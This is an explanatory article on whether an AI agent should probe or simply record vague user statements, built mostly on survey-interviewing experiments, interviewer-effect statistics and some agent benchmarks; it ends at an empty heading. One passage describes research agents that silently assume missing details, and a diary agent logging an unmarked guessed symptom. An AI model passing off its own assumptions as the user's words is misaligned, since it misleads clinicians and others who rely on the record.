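# When an AI agent should probe and when it should record what a user says

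## What does it mean to probe, and what does it mean to record?

People often tell an AI agent less than it needs to know, or say something it could take in more than one way. Such a statement, whether it is a symptom, a complaint, a survey answer or a task, is an underspecified report. The agent can record it, which means storing the person's own words and leaving the gaps visible, or probe, which means asking a follow-up question. Survey researchers have argued for decades about whether human interviewers should probe or record. Much of the evidence on whether a follow-up question improves or distorts an answer comes from their experiments, from drug trials and, more recently, from tests of AI interviewers and agents.

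*Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey* (Conrad and Schober, 2000) opens with an imagined exchange from the Current Population Survey, the main labor force survey in the United States. An interviewer asks whether the respondent had more than one job last week, counting part-time, evening and weekend work. The respondent hesitates and says, "I baby-sit for different people—is that one job or more than one?" The respondent has not yet given the yes or no that the question requires.

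In strictly standardized interviewing, the interviewer reads every question as worded and lets the respondent interpret it, so she would not answer the babysitter's question. She would use a neutral probe, a follow-up that suggests no answer, such as rereading the question, asking "Is that a yes or a no?", or saying "Whatever it means to you." The babysitter then has to decide alone, and another in the same position may decide the other way.

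In conversational interviewing, the interviewer also reads the question as worded, but then adds whatever explanation the respondent needs to understand it as its designers intended. She would explain that babysitting for several families counts as one job. The official definition of a multiple jobholder excludes people who do the same type of work for several employers if that is common in their occupation, and it lists babysitters as an example. So the correct answer is no, which would be hard to guess from the wording.

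Few survey organizations keep to either extreme. Some let interviewers read a scripted definition when a respondent asks for one. Conrad and Schober found that Current Population Survey interviewers were given conflicting training materials. One set allowed only verbatim repetition and neutral probes, while another instructed interviewers to clear up misunderstandings before moving on.

### The agent's four options

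An agent can do what either interviewer would do, leave the gap alone, or fill it provisionally. Suppose a user types "the new pills make me feel off" to an agent that keeps a medication diary.

| Option | What the agent does | Whose words fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Record as given | Stores the sentence with the date and leaves the fields for drug and symptom blank | Nobody's |
| Proceed on a stated assumption | Logs dizziness and replies, "I've taken 'off' to mean dizzy. Tell me if that's wrong." | The agent's, unless the user objects |
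| Probe neutrally | Replies, "Tell me more about that." | The user's |
| Clarify with content | Replies, "By 'off', do you mean dizzy, sick, tired or something else?" | The agent's, if the user picks from the list |

Clarification means settling what a word or question means when either side asks. Its narrowest form here would be a confirmation probe, a yes/no question that checks whether the agent has read the message correctly, such as "Do you mean dizzy?" A neutral probe keeps the agent's words out of the diary, but the answer may be too vague to use, such as "I just don't feel right." The list of symptoms is more likely to produce an entry that a nurse can act on. But it also suggests words the user might never have chosen, and drug trials have measured how much such prompting changes the side effects people report.

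An agent can also make an assumption without telling anyone. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied deep research agents, which search the web at length and write cited reports. It distinguished agents that asked about an incomplete query, agents that stated an assumption and carried on, and agents that did not recognize the gap. Even agents that recognized it often went ahead without asking. In the diary, if the agent assumed "dizziness" and didn't mark it as an assumption, the entry would look exactly like one the user had typed, and a doctor reading it later would have no reason to doubt it.

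### Missing information and ambiguous information

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on computer tasks, distinguishes ambiguous information in an instruction, which has several reasonable readings, from missing information, which is a key requirement the instruction omits. Either defect can affect a task's goal, its context (which files or sources to use) or its constraints (what the agent may not touch). In the fully specified version of one task, the user asks for a precise count of the lines in a file. In the ambiguous version, the user asks for a suitable summary of the file, and in the missing version, the user identifies the file without saying what to produce.

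The pills message has both defects. The user has not said when the feeling began or what dose they take. "The new pills" is clear enough if the agent can see a prescription list with one recent entry, but ambiguous if the list has two. An agent with access to that list should check it before asking the user, because it may already contain the missing information.

"Off" is harder to classify. *Introduction to MedDRA* (Sharma, 2021), a set of training slides on a dictionary for coding medical events, gives examples of unclear wording from clinical reports. "Decreased BS" might refer to breath sounds, bowel sounds or blood sugar. "Glucose of 40" lacks both a unit and the source of the specimen, which could be blood, urine or spinal fluid. Sharma classes a patient's report of feeling "fuzzy" or "weird" as vague information, and "off" belongs with those words because it has many possible meanings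 and no short list to choose from. When no clarification is available, a coder can record "Glucose of 40" as "Glucose abnormal", which is less specific and assumes less.

The type of gap affects which question is useful. If a reporter writes an ambiguous term such as "BS", the agent can list the three possible readings in one question and the reporter can pick one. Listing three possible start dates for a symptom would only be guessing, so the agent would do better to ask when it started. Ambiguity is also easier to notice than missing information, because the ambiguous word is in the text. When a user never mentions that a folder is off limits, nothing in the message shows that something was left out.

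Huang and colleagues found that missing information lowered the agents' success more than ambiguous information did, whether it concerned goals, context or constraints. Part of the drop came from how they scored the tasks. They held agents to the full set of constraints even when the instruction had left some out, and nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that stopped to ask could end with an unfinished task. They therefore measured the effect of missing information when questions go unanswered, and did not test how much a good question would help.

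### What the record is for

Whether a gap needs filling at all depends on the purpose of the record, and on whose meaning settles a doubt.

One purpose is to measure a fact. In that case, the people who designed the form or survey decide what its terms mean. Houtkoop-Steenstra, in *Interaction and the Standardized Survey Interview*, gives the example of researchers who want to know what share of a population visited a museum last year. They must decide whether an art gallery is a museum and whether dropping in is a visit, and a respondent who uses another definition gives a wrong answer in good faith.

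Another purpose is to capture a person's own account, in which case the speaker is the authority. The FDA's *Patient-Focused Drug Development Glossary* defines a patient-reported outcome as a measurement based on a report that comes directly from the patient, with no interpretation by a clinician or anyone else. It gives pain and nausea as examples of things that only such reports can measure. An interview can supply a patient-reported outcome only if the interviewer records just the patient's response, so the interviewer may ask questions but may not improve the answers.

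The remaining purpose is to carry out a request and produce the result the user wants. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should behave, says Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, a user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several, and a user who wants an essay to flow better probably does not want its content changed. It also says Claude should not assume too much about what the user "really" wants, and should ask in cases of genuine ambiguity. OpenAI's equivalent document (2025) tells the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. One of its examples is "clean up my desktop", which could mean tidying files or deleting them. Both documents describe intended behavior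 and are not evidence of what the models do.

An agent should treat the same sentence about pills differently for each purpose. On a trial's safety form, the sentence begins an adverse event report, and the investigators will want to know what happened and when. An adverse event is any unwanted medical occurrence during treatment, whether or not the treatment caused it. In a patient's diary, the word "off" may be exactly what should be kept. If the user adds "so please move my check-up forward", the agent can probably move the appointment without finding out what "off" means.

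### Whose meaning is in doubt

In a survey, clarification mostly tells the respondent what the question means. Conrad and Schober present two interviews with the same respondent about how many people live in the home. In the first, which is standardized, the respondent says five, then mentions a sister at college who is there in the summer. The interviewer asks how many people the respondent would say live there, and writes down five. In the second, a different, conversational interviewer explains that the count leaves out people who are away at school, and the respondent changes the answer to four. The sister comes up in both interviews, but the respondent learns the survey's definition of living somewhere only in the second.

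An agent usually has no such definition to pass on. The user chose the words, and the agent has to learn what the user means by them. Wen and colleagues studied what people leave out, using two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent. They compared the first and last versions of questions that the researchers reworded after seeing an answer. In 176 of 203 pairs, the last version included information that the first lacked. Of those 176 first versions, 45 percent lacked limits on scope, such as a period or a population, 37 percent lacked a precise technical term, and 33 percent lacked preferences about the answer. Three people are a small sample, and the study compared only reworded questions, so the figures describe what was missing when an answer disappointed, not how often questions are incomplete.

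Those missing technical terms are a reason not to rely on neutral probes alone. A user who does not know a term cannot supply it when asked to say more, but may recognize it when the agent offers it. Wen and colleagues add that users may not yet have a clear idea of what they need, in which case a question may help them form the intention it asks about. The contrast with surveys is only partial, though. Conversational interviewers also learn to ask respondents about their circumstances, and an agent that fills in an official form, like an interviewer, has definitions to explain. Survey experiments apply most directly to agents of that kind.

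### Bias, variance and the dispute over wording

Measurement error is the difference between the recorded answer and the true one. If many interviewers put the same question to the same sort of people, the average error is the bias, and the scatter of the results around their own average is the variance. The two add up in a standard way:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

The part of an answer that depends on who asked is the interviewer effect, and differences between interviewers add to the variance.

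Interviewer variance can be zero while bias is large, as an invented example shows. Suppose a survey asks babysitters whether they have more than one job. They all work for several families, but the official definition counts that as one job, so the true share of multiple jobholders is 0 percent. If 60 percent say yes regardless of who interviews them, every standardized interviewer reports 60 percent. The variance is zero, the bias is 60 points, and the mean squared error is 3,600. Now suppose conversational interviewers explain the definition. Half explain it well and report 0 percent, and half explain it badly and report 20 percent. The bias is then 10 points, the variance is 100, and the mean squared error is 200. But if only 5 percent of the babysitters had misunderstood the question to begin with, the standardized interviewers' mean squared error would have been 25, and the explanations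 would have increased it.

The survey methodologists Fowler and Mangione made the best-known case for standardized wording in 1990. Under their rules, as reproduced by Houtkoop-Steenstra, interviewers read questions exactly as worded, probe inadequate answers in a non-directive way, record answers without using their own discretion, and give no feedback on what a respondent has said. Any probe that a respondent can answer with yes or no counts as directive. When everyone hears the same words, researchers can attribute differences between answers to differences between people. Small changes in wording can change the answers. When pollsters asked British people whether they accepted a recommendation to "come out of" the Common Market, the side in favor of membership led by 0.2 points. When the recommendation was to "stay in", that side led by 18.2 points. Interviewers who improvise could each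 shift the answers in a different way.

The weak point is the assumption that the same words mean the same thing to everyone. Houtkoop-Steenstra cites a test by William Belson, who asked 59 people how many days a week they usually watched television and then had a second interviewer find out what they had understood. Fifteen thought "watching" meant having the set on, and five did not take "you" to mean only themselves. The rules are also awkward. Fowler and Mangione's suggested introduction invites respondents to ask whenever they are unclear about what is wanted, but if a respondent asks what a term means and the questionnaire has no definition, the interviewer must tell them to interpret it as they like.

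Suchman and Jordan, also writing in 1990, argued that this rigidity deprives people of their usual ways of making sure they understand each other. Schegloff (2002), in *Survey Interviews as Talk-in-Interaction*, reproduces some of their transcripts. In one, a doctor asked to compare himself with other doctors begins, "I think I'm pretty similar to most doctors." Allowed to continue, he describes most doctors as committed to drugs and surgery, and places himself in a small holistic group. An interviewer who had stopped at his first sentence would have recorded the opposite of his view. In another, a woman says that her family's income was more than $20,000, and the interviewer then reads out a long list of income sources to include. She has to repeat her answer, and she adds words to it, apparently unsure whether the interviewer had understood her.

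Schegloff broadly agrees with Suchman and Jordan but doubts that letting people talk is neutral. In conversation, a pause after an answer often signals that the listener is about to disagree, and speakers respond by backing off from what they have said. He guesses that a short silence preceded the doctor's reversal. If so, the doctor may have been reacting partly to the interviewer.

The two camps also judge success differently. According to Conrad and Schober, supporters of standardized interviewing look for low interviewer variance, while supporters of conversational interviewing look for answers that fit the designers' concepts. Low interviewer variance suggests that interviewers did not push answers in different directions, but it does not rule out that respondents misread the question on their own, as the 60 percent of babysitters did. Answers that fit the concepts in one study do not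 guarantee that other interviewers would explain those concepts equally well.

Conrad's summary of his 1997 work with Schober, in *Conversational Interviewing*, describes a way to settle the dispute by experiment. Each side may be right in different circumstances. Both techniques should give accurate answers when respondents have no doubt how a question applies to their lives. Flexible interviewing should do better when the mapping is complicated, meaning that a person's circumstances don't obviously fit the question's concepts. For example, a babysitter who works for several families probably can't answer the question about jobs without help, though one who works for a single family can.

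## When does clarification make answers more accurate?

An ordinary survey is a poor test of Schober and Conrad's 1997 prediction that explanations help only in complicated cases, because researchers who see two different answers rarely know which is right. In *Misunderstanding Standardized Language in Research Interviews*, Schober, Conrad and Fricker (2004) had people answer questions about fictional lives, so the researchers knew the correct answers. Their experiment includes data from the 1997 study.

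### An experiment with known answers

Professional Census Bureau interviewers telephoned respondents in a government laboratory in Washington. The respondents answered on behalf of invented people, using floor plans, job descriptions and receipts. One question asked whether the person had bought household furniture. Some respondents had a receipt for an end table, which is clearly furniture. Others had a receipt for a floor lamp, and their correct answer was no because the official definition excludes lamps.

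The 12 questions came from government surveys of employment, housing and purchases. Each respondent answered six from straightforward scenarios and six from complicated ones, and the interviewers never saw the scenarios. An official definition settled every case, so the researchers could mark each answer right or wrong. "Accurate" here means only that an answer agrees with the definition. A respondent who counts a lamp as furniture, for example, is wrong only because the survey's definition excludes lamps.

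The experiment had 55 interviewers and 109 respondents. All the interviewers spent about an hour learning the definitions, including those who would not be allowed to use them. Each then learned one of five techniques. The strictly standardized group used only neutral probes. Two groups could explain a term if the respondent explicitly asked, and two more could also explain it whenever they thought the respondent needed help. In each of these pairs, one group read out the official definition, at least a full sentence at a time, and the other could use its own words. Interviewers who could both offer help unasked and use their own words were doing conversational interviewing.

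The researchers defined an explicit request strictly. An interviewer who had to wait for one could clarify the question after "Does babysitting for two families count as one job or two?" but not after "Well, I babysit for two families" or an answer that just sounded unsure.

On straightforward scenarios, respondents in all five groups were almost always right. On complicated ones, the technique made a large difference.

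| When interviewers could explain | How they explained | Correct answers, complicated scenarios | Median interview (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 27% | 3.41 |
| Only on request | Official text | 59% | 7.83 |
| Only on request | Own words | 55% | 7.43 |
| Whenever it seemed needed | Official text | 66% | 7.62 |
| Whenever it seemed needed | Own words | 87% | 11.47 |

*Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today's and Tomorrow's Surveys*, a 2005 review by Conrad and Schober, is the source of the three middle percentages. Answering requests with a script roughly doubled accuracy. Letting interviewers also offer help unasked, or use their own words, made little further difference, but allowing both added 28 points. This is probably because respondents often failed to ask, and interviewers who had to read whole sentences couldn't easily pick out the part that mattered. In one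 interview, a respondent asked what "part-time" meant, heard a long definition of a job, and replied, "Okay. Now what was your question again?"

The transcripts suggest that clarification has to address the respondent's actual difficulty, and that extra attention from an interviewer is not enough. In 46 of the 340 complicated cases in which interviewers gave some clarification, they gave only parts of the definition that had no bearing on the scenario. Respondents answered 15 of those 46 correctly, or 33 percent, hardly better than the 27 percent who were right with no clarification. These cases were not randomly assigned, however, and may have been harder than the rest.

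Interviewers in this experiment seldom explained things wrongly, though supporters of standardized interviewing also worry that they will. The interviewers' information was entirely accurate for 411 of the 432 questions on which they gave clarification.

The researchers collected the data for the first and last rows of the table in 1996 and for the middle three rows in 1998. They did not repeat the 1996 conditions in 1998 because the call center did not have enough interviewers. The 60-point gap between standardized and conversational interviewing comes entirely from the 1996 data. Comparisons between the middle rows and the outer ones are a little less secure because they span the two years, though the interviewers and respondents were similar in both.

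Schober and colleagues also asked 11 other interviewers from the same call center to work as usual, with 21 respondents and the same scenarios. Respondents were right in 98 percent of straightforward cases and 36 percent of complicated ones, much like the strictly standardized group. The interviewers left the script on about a fifth of the questions, mostly to ask a question of their own. When one respondent said a house originally had two bedrooms "but they're using three", the interviewer asked whether two rooms had been designed as bedrooms, which is the official test. When interviewers left the script on complicated cases, accuracy rose to 79 percent. But they chose when to do so, and some of their questions nearly dictated the answer, including one about whether a retired man's gardening was a business.

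### People answering about their own lives

The researchers had made half of the laboratory scenarios complicated. If people's real circumstances nearly always fit the questions, explanations would mostly waste time. Conrad and Schober looked for the benefit outside the laboratory with a national telephone survey. In it, 227 people were interviewed twice at home, about a week apart, with the same ten questions on housing and purchases. The first interview was always standardized. The second was standardized for 118 people and conversational for the other 109, who were chosen at random.

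The researchers had no receipts or household records to check the answers against, so they looked for two indirect signs of accuracy. One was whether people changed their answers in a second interview. People changed 11.0 percent of their answers when that interview was standardized, which is normal for repeated government survey interviews and probably reflects slips of memory. They changed 21.8 percent when it was conversational. The higher rate alone is weak evidence of better accuracy, since a different style of interview could unsettle people's answers without improving them.

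The other sign was whether people's purchases supported their answers. Anyone who said yes to a question about purchases had to list them, and the researchers checked each list against the official definition. In the first interview, 57 percent of the listed purchases fitted the definition. In the second, the share was still 57 percent for the standardized group but 95 percent for the conversational group.

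The changes people made in conversational interviews were also mostly corrections. Of the purchases they added by switching to yes, 90 percent fitted the definition, compared with only 21 percent of those they dropped by switching to no. In the standardized interviews, both figures were close to half, so a change was about as likely to introduce a mistake as to remove one.

One of these corrections involved the respondent whose sister was away at college, and who first counted five people at home and then four. The standardized interviewer heard about the sister and had learned in training the definition that determined whether to count her, but the rules allowed only a neutral probe.

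In the conversational interview, the interviewer began to explain before the respondent had mentioned the sister. The interviewer accepted "five" and then listed the people to leave out: overnight guests, visitors, and anyone living away on business, in the armed forces or at school. "Okay then four," said the respondent, "We have one that's in school."

The list covered common mistakes, and one happened to apply. The conversational interviewer had not noticed any confusion. An agent that isn't allowed to explain the definition, like the standardized interviewer, could at least store the remark about the sister beside the number, so that someone who knows the definition could correct the count later.

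The telephone study has other weaknesses besides the lack of records. People who said no to a purchase question in both interviews listed no purchases, so the study couldn't detect any mistakes they made. Conversational interviewers began by telling respondents that official definitions might differ from their own ideas and that they should ask if they had the slightest doubt, and the study can't separate the effect of that warning from that of the explanations. A later face-to-face survey in Germany did have records to check answers against, and conversational interviewing improved accuracy there too, according to *Interviewer-respondent interactions in conversational and standardized interviewing*.

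### Could better wording do the same job?

Conrad and Schober's telephone data suggest that rewriting a question to prevent misunderstandings works only for some questions. They found 139 misunderstandings of a question about moving expenses. In 130 of them, people counted their own travel costs or do-it-yourself expenses such as renting a truck. Asking about "professional moving" and excluding the respondent's own transport costs would have prevented most of those. But when the question was about household furniture, people misunderstood 23 of the 26 parts of the definition. A question that covered them all would be very long, and every respondent would have to listen to it.

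Many misunderstandings also do no harm. Someone who has the wrong idea of what counts as a moving expense, but has not moved, will still correctly answer no. Conrad and Schober's review describes a study of smoking questions in which 125 people answered first as usual and then again with definitions. Respondents understood a question differently from its designers on at least one point more than 59 percent of the time, but gave an unreliable answer in only 45 percent of those cases. An agent that tried to correct every difference in meaning would therefore ask many questions that could not change the result. Still, the misunderstandings that did matter could be serious. When asked whether they had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives, some people counted marijuana or cigars, and others left out cigarettes they had not bought themselves. These readings misclassified 10 percent of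 respondents as smokers or non-smokers for the rest of the survey.

### Why waiting for people to ask fails

People often don't ask for help when they need it, so an agent that saves effort by explaining terms only on request would leave some misunderstandings in place. In the laboratory, respondents who could get clarification asked for it in 47 percent of complicated cases and 16 percent of straightforward ones, so they had some sense of when they needed it. In the conversational interviews with people at home that Conrad and Schober transcribed, respondents asked for clarification on only 6 of 165 questions, or 4 percent, even though the interviewers had urged them to. The interviewers started 137 of the 143 clarifications themselves.

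People might keep quiet because they don't want to look ignorant, or because putting a doubt into words takes effort. They might also have no doubt at all, since "bedroom" and "job" are ordinary words. *Bringing Features of Human Dialogue to Web Surveys* (Conrad, Schober and Coiner, 2007) helps to separate these reasons. In its experiment, 54 respondents answered the laboratory questions in a web browser, where most could click a highlighted word for its definition. Clicking takes little effort, and no interviewer is there to judge them.

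Accuracy depended on the instructions. Respondents who were told only that definitions were available clicked for them in 23 percent of complicated cases. They answered 52.1 percent of all complicated cases correctly, which was not reliably better than the 40.9 percent accuracy of people who had no definitions. Other respondents were told that they might not get the right answer without the definitions, because the authors might be thinking about the question differently. They clicked in 83 percent of complicated cases and answered 81.1 percent correctly. So making definitions easy to get was not enough, and most people used them only once they suspected that they might be wrong. The warning did not make people better at telling which questions were tricky. They clicked just as often when the scenario was straightforward, though they moved on sooner when the definition turned out not to matter.

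People also check what a word means more often when a mistake would affect them. In another experiment in the 2005 review, some participants answered a survey question about how many bedrooms a house had, and others needed the number of bedrooms to look up its rent in a table. The people looking up the rent asked for definitions in 47.7 percent of complicated cases, and the survey respondents in 23.4 percent. Someone who gives an agent a task is probably more like the people looking up the rent, because the result will affect them, but even those people didn't ask in about half of the complicated cases.

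Seeing an irrelevant piece of a definition can prompt people to ask for the rest. Another web study in the same review added one piece of the official definition to the question. When the piece applied to the respondent's scenario, people asked for the full definition no more often than with the original wording. When it was irrelevant, such as a note about live-in servants for a family that had none, requests rose from 25.0 to 42.7 percent. People apparently inferred from the note that even "living in a house" had complications. Irrelevant clarification barely helped in the telephone experiment, but on the web people could go on to read the rest of the definition, which improved their answers.

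### Offering help before anyone asks

If people won't ask for help, the interviewer or the software has to detect when they need it. According to the same review, when the scenario in the laboratory interviews was complicated, respondents who had not asked for help were more likely to say "um", restart a sentence, pause for longer or describe their situation ("I bought a floor lamp") instead of answering yes or no. A web form without speech input can measure how long someone has been inactive.

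In their first web experiment, Conrad and colleagues had the software ask some respondents "Do you want help?" when they took longer than the median time people without definitions had needed for complicated scenarios. The offers didn't improve accuracy. Respondents who could receive them got 66.4 percent of complicated cases right, compared with 67.5 percent for those who could only click for help themselves. Only 8 of the 22 people who could have received unrequested help did. People who had read the warning about definitions usually clicked before the time ran out. The others usually answered before then, often wrongly, so waiting for a pause missed misunderstandings in people who were confident.

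The second experiment had 114 participants, half under 35 and half over 65, and used a shorter time limit. When time ran out, a definition appeared on the screen with a tone. The limit was the same for everyone in one version and depended on age in another. Older people generally answer more slowly, so a pause that signals confusion in a 25-year-old may be ordinary thinking in a 75-year-old.

| Help available | Correct answers, complicated scenarios | Satisfaction (0 to 4) |
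|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 2.39 |
| On click only | 35% | 3.40 |
| On click, or after a fixed pause | 48% | 2.89 |
| On click, or after a pause set by age | 58% | 2.50 |
| Definition always shown | 70% | 2.63 |

Adjusting the time limit for age helped only the younger group. Their accuracy rose from 46 percent with the fixed limit to 70 percent with the adjusted one, almost as high as when the definition was always on the screen. Older people got 50 percent right with the fixed limit and 46 percent with the adjusted one. The adjustment shortened the limit for younger people and lengthened it for older people, so the older group waited longer for help and received it less often.

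Younger people may have done better with the shorter limit just because they got more help. They saw a definition in 94 percent of complicated cases, up from 72 percent. This explanation is at least as likely as the one Conrad and colleagues gave, that the software had learned to detect when younger people needed help. Each version that offered help also had only ten people from each age group. The experiment is good evidence that help after a short pause works better than waiting for a click, but weaker evidence that an agent should set the pause by age.

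Respondents did not enjoy the help that improved their answers most. They were happiest when they could click for a definition and the software did not interrupt them, but this version produced the least accurate answers of those that offered any help. Someone who tests a questioning agent by asking users how they liked it could easily choose a less accurate version.

Showing every definition to everyone avoids the problem of timing, but it works only if people read them. *Improving Understanding of Survey Questions with Multimodal Clarification* (Spiegelman and Conrad, 2025) analyzes answers that 1,014 people gave to a web survey in 2018. People stayed on the page long enough to read the definition only 29 percent of the time when it was a dense paragraph, compared with 65 percent when it was shorter and in bullet points. Their answers fitted the definitions best when they got a short text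 together with a short recording that worded the same points differently. Respondents were answering about their own lives, so the researchers could check only whether the numbers moved in the expected direction, such as fewer reported hours of watching television when the definition excluded streaming.

### Opinion questions

Most of the questions in these studies concerned facts or behavior. *The Benefits of Conversational Interviewing Are Independent of Who Asks the Questions* (Hubbard, Conrad and Antoun, 2020) also tested opinion questions. It used the Surveys of Consumers, a monthly telephone survey of Americans' views of the economy. At the end of the standardized interview, interviewers asked 490 people ten of the questions again, five about facts and five about opinions. The repeat was randomly assigned to be either standardized or conversational.

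People changed 9.0 percent of their answers to factual questions when the repeat was conversational, and 6.8 percent when it was not. For opinion questions, they changed 27.8 percent and 19.7 percent. Hubbard and colleagues concluded that clarification improves understanding of both kinds of question.

For the opinion questions, that conclusion goes further than the evidence. The researchers measured quality only by whether answers changed. In the earlier telephone study, lists of purchases gave independent evidence that the changes were improvements, but opinions can't be checked that way. The definitions may also have replaced people's own standards. One question asked whether respondents were better or worse off financially than a year ago, and interviewers could explain that "better off" meant having more money left over at the end of each month or adding less debt. Someone who has a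 safer job this year but saves a little less might say "better off" at first and "worse off" after hearing the definition. The second answer fits what the researchers wanted to measure, but it isn't clearly a more accurate report of how the person sees their finances.

Explaining the answer options had the largest effect. When interviewers could define the labels on a scale, 40 percent of answers changed, against 23 percent in standardized interviews. When they could define words in the question itself, 20 percent changed, against 17 percent, which is not a reliable difference. One question asked how risky it is to drive while drowsy, and its scale defined "extremely risky" as causing an accident every time. Few people use the phrase that way, so someone who thought drowsy driving very dangerous might well choose a milder label after hearing the definition. The pattern held when the researchers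 left that question out, but they had only five opinion questions in total. Schober and colleagues had warned in 2004 that defining a word such as "happiness" might bias the answers, and this study does not rule that out.

The same caution applies to an agent that asks how someone feels. An agent can explain what a form means by "household" and expect a more accurate answer, but if it explains what "tired" means, the user may only end up answering a different question.

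### What an extra minute buys

Clarification made interviews longer in every telephone comparison. Across the five groups in the laboratory experiment, accuracy on complicated cases was about seven percentage points higher for each additional minute. This relation is based on only five group averages, though Schober and colleagues describe it as a nearly perfect straight line. Three groups averaged between 7.4 and 7.8 minutes, with accuracy ranging from 55 to 66 percent, so the two groups at the extremes largely determine the slope. Among these three groups, interviewers who could volunteer the official text got more correct answers than those who had to wait for a request, and took no longer.

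The effort needed to get a better answer also depends on how many cases are complicated. The differences in the telephone studies are roughly as follows.

| Study | Extra time | Gain over standardized interviewing | Gain per extra minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schober and colleagues, laboratory | 8 minutes | 3.6 more correct answers out of 12 | 0.45 |
| Conrad and Schober, national telephone survey | 4 minutes | 1.1 more changed answers out of 10 | 0.27 |
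| Hubbard and colleagues, Surveys of Consumers | 1 minute | 0.5 more changed answers out of 10 | 0.5 |

The laboratory row is the only one based on answers that the researchers knew to be correct. Interviews in the national telephone survey took a median of 9 minutes instead of 5, and some of the extra time was spent explaining the unusual interview style. The higher rate in the Surveys of Consumers comes partly from opinion questions, for which a changed answer may not be a better one.

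Much of the added time went to people who did not need help. In the laboratory, conversational interviews used more than four times as many words on straightforward cases as standardized interviews did, although accuracy on those cases was already close to perfect. For 44 percent of the questions in the national telephone survey, interviewers gave definitions right after reading the question, before the respondent had said anything. Of all their interventions, 76 percent did not change the answer. In the German recordings, interviewers also explained terms to people who had shown no sign of confusion.

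Hubbard and colleagues gave 16 interviewers a listening test that measured how well they judged a speaker's situation from tone of voice. High scorers almost never gave a definition before the respondent had spoken. They finished the conversational questions in 2.99 minutes on average, compared with 3.49 for low scorers, and respondents changed just as many answers with either group. Among the low scorers, 35 percent of answers changed when a definition followed a sign of trouble, such as a pause or an "um", and 24 percent when it came straight after the question.

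By that measure, an agent should wait for a sign of trouble before explaining anything. But 24 percent is still a substantial share, and some of those people might have given no sign. The respondent with the sister at college simply said "Five", so an interviewer who waited for a hesitation would have recorded the wrong number.

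## Does flexible questioning make answers depend on who asks?

A conversational interviewer may explain a question well, badly or not at all, so two people in the same situation could give different answers because different interviewers called them. According to *Collaborative Research*, the project description for a large experiment in Germany, government agencies in particular have hesitated to use conversational interviewing, partly because they fear such differences and partly because the interviews take longer.

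### Measuring an interviewer's influence

Survey researchers measure the interviewer effect with the intra-interviewer correlation, ρ (rho). Ackermann-Piek, Schröder and colleagues (2019), in *Interviewer Effects in Standardized Surveys*, define it as the share of the total variance in answers that comes from differences between interviewers:

ρ = variance between interviewers / (variance between interviewers + variance within each interviewer's set of respondents)

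A ρ of 0 means that knowing who asked the question doesn't help predict the answer, and a ρ of 1 means that everyone who spoke to the same interviewer gave the same answer. Real values are close to 0, but even a small value can noticeably affect results. Suppose half of a population would say yes to a question. The total variance is then 0.25, and if ρ is 0.01, the variance between interviewers is 0.0025. Its square root is 0.05, so a typical interviewer's long-run result would be about five percentage points above or below the average.

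The harm depends on workload, because an interviewer's habits affect every interview they do. If each interviewer does m interviews, the variance of a survey average grows by a factor that researchers call the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The formula comes from the variance of a sum of m answers, which equals the sum of their variances plus a covariance for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs. If each answer has variance σ² and each pair has covariance ρσ², the total is mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. Without any interviewer effect, it would be mσ².

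With ρ = 0.01 and 50 interviews per interviewer, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.01 = 1.49. A survey of 1,000 people is then only as precise as a survey of about 671 people (1,000 / 1.49) with no interviewer effect. The same calculation for other values gives these results.

| Interviews per interviewer | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.02 | ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 917 | 847 | 690 |
| 50 | 671 | 505 | 290 |
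| 1,000 (one interviewer does them all) | 91 | 48 | 20 |

*The Past, Present, and Future of Research on Interviewer Effects* (Olson, Smyth and colleagues, 2020) reports values of ρ from 0.001 to 0.20 and higher, with medians typically below 0.02. Ackermann-Piek and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a ρ under 0.05 needs no action. That seems too lenient for interviewers with heavy workloads, since a ρ of 0.05 at 50 interviews each reduces the survey's information by 71 percent. Ackermann-Piek and colleagues also recommend limiting each interviewer to between 10 and 50 interviews, depending on experience and training, which is the easier remedy if nobody knows how to lower ρ itself.

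### How probing raises ρ

Interviewers have more ways to influence answers when they follow up than when they only read questions aloud. Suppose a survey asks how many days a week people watch television, and many respondents say "most days". One interviewer always asks, "Would that be five or six?" Another asks, "How many days is that?" A third doesn't probe and enters five. Someone who watches every day might say six to the first interviewer, say seven to the second, and be recorded as five by the third.

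These habits raise ρ because each interviewer repeats them. If an interviewer probed differently each time, the answers would vary more, but the extra variation would mostly average out over 50 interviews. Training interviewers to probe alike therefore lowers ρ, even if they all ask "Would that be five or six?" and people who watch every day give answers that are too low.

In 1992, Mangione, Fowler and Louis linked interviewer effects to probing, and later researchers cite their study for that mechanism. In *Separating interviewer and sampling-point effects*, Schnell and Kreuter (2005) found that for most questions, interviewers explained more of the similarity between answers than neighborhoods did. Unfamiliar or loosely defined questions let interviewers draw out different interpretations. Studies have also tried to explain interviewer effects by interviewers' age, sex and experience, which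 are easy to look up. Ackermann-Piek and colleagues, drawing partly on West and Blom's 2017 research synthesis *Explaining Interviewer Effects*, conclude that these traits have no consistent effect across surveys and cannot explain the differences alone. Interviewing style is among the few factors that mattered in most studies.

Interviewers can affect answers about as much when they cannot probe, which suggests that probing is not the main cause of these effects. *Interviewer Effects in Live Video and Prerecorded Video Interviewing* (West, Ong and colleagues, 2021) compared eight interviewers asking 36 questions in live video calls with recordings of the same interviewers reading the questions for a web survey. The recordings could not probe, nod or explain. The average ρ was 0.013 for the 279 live interviews and 0.012 for the 345 recorded ones. Only one question, about volunteer work, had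 significantly more interviewer variance in the live calls.

That result is weak evidence against probing as a cause of differences between interviewers. Most estimates of ρ in both groups were zero or close to it, and eight interviewers are too few to detect modest differences. The questions, such as how often respondents had eaten in restaurants, also gave them little to ask about. One interviewer stood out in the live calls, with relatively high results on the three items the researchers plotted. Only 54 percent of this interviewer's respondents said they were very comfortable, the lowest share of the eight, and two felt they could not answer honestly. So an interviewer's manner can affect answers, as well as their probes.

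### The German experiment

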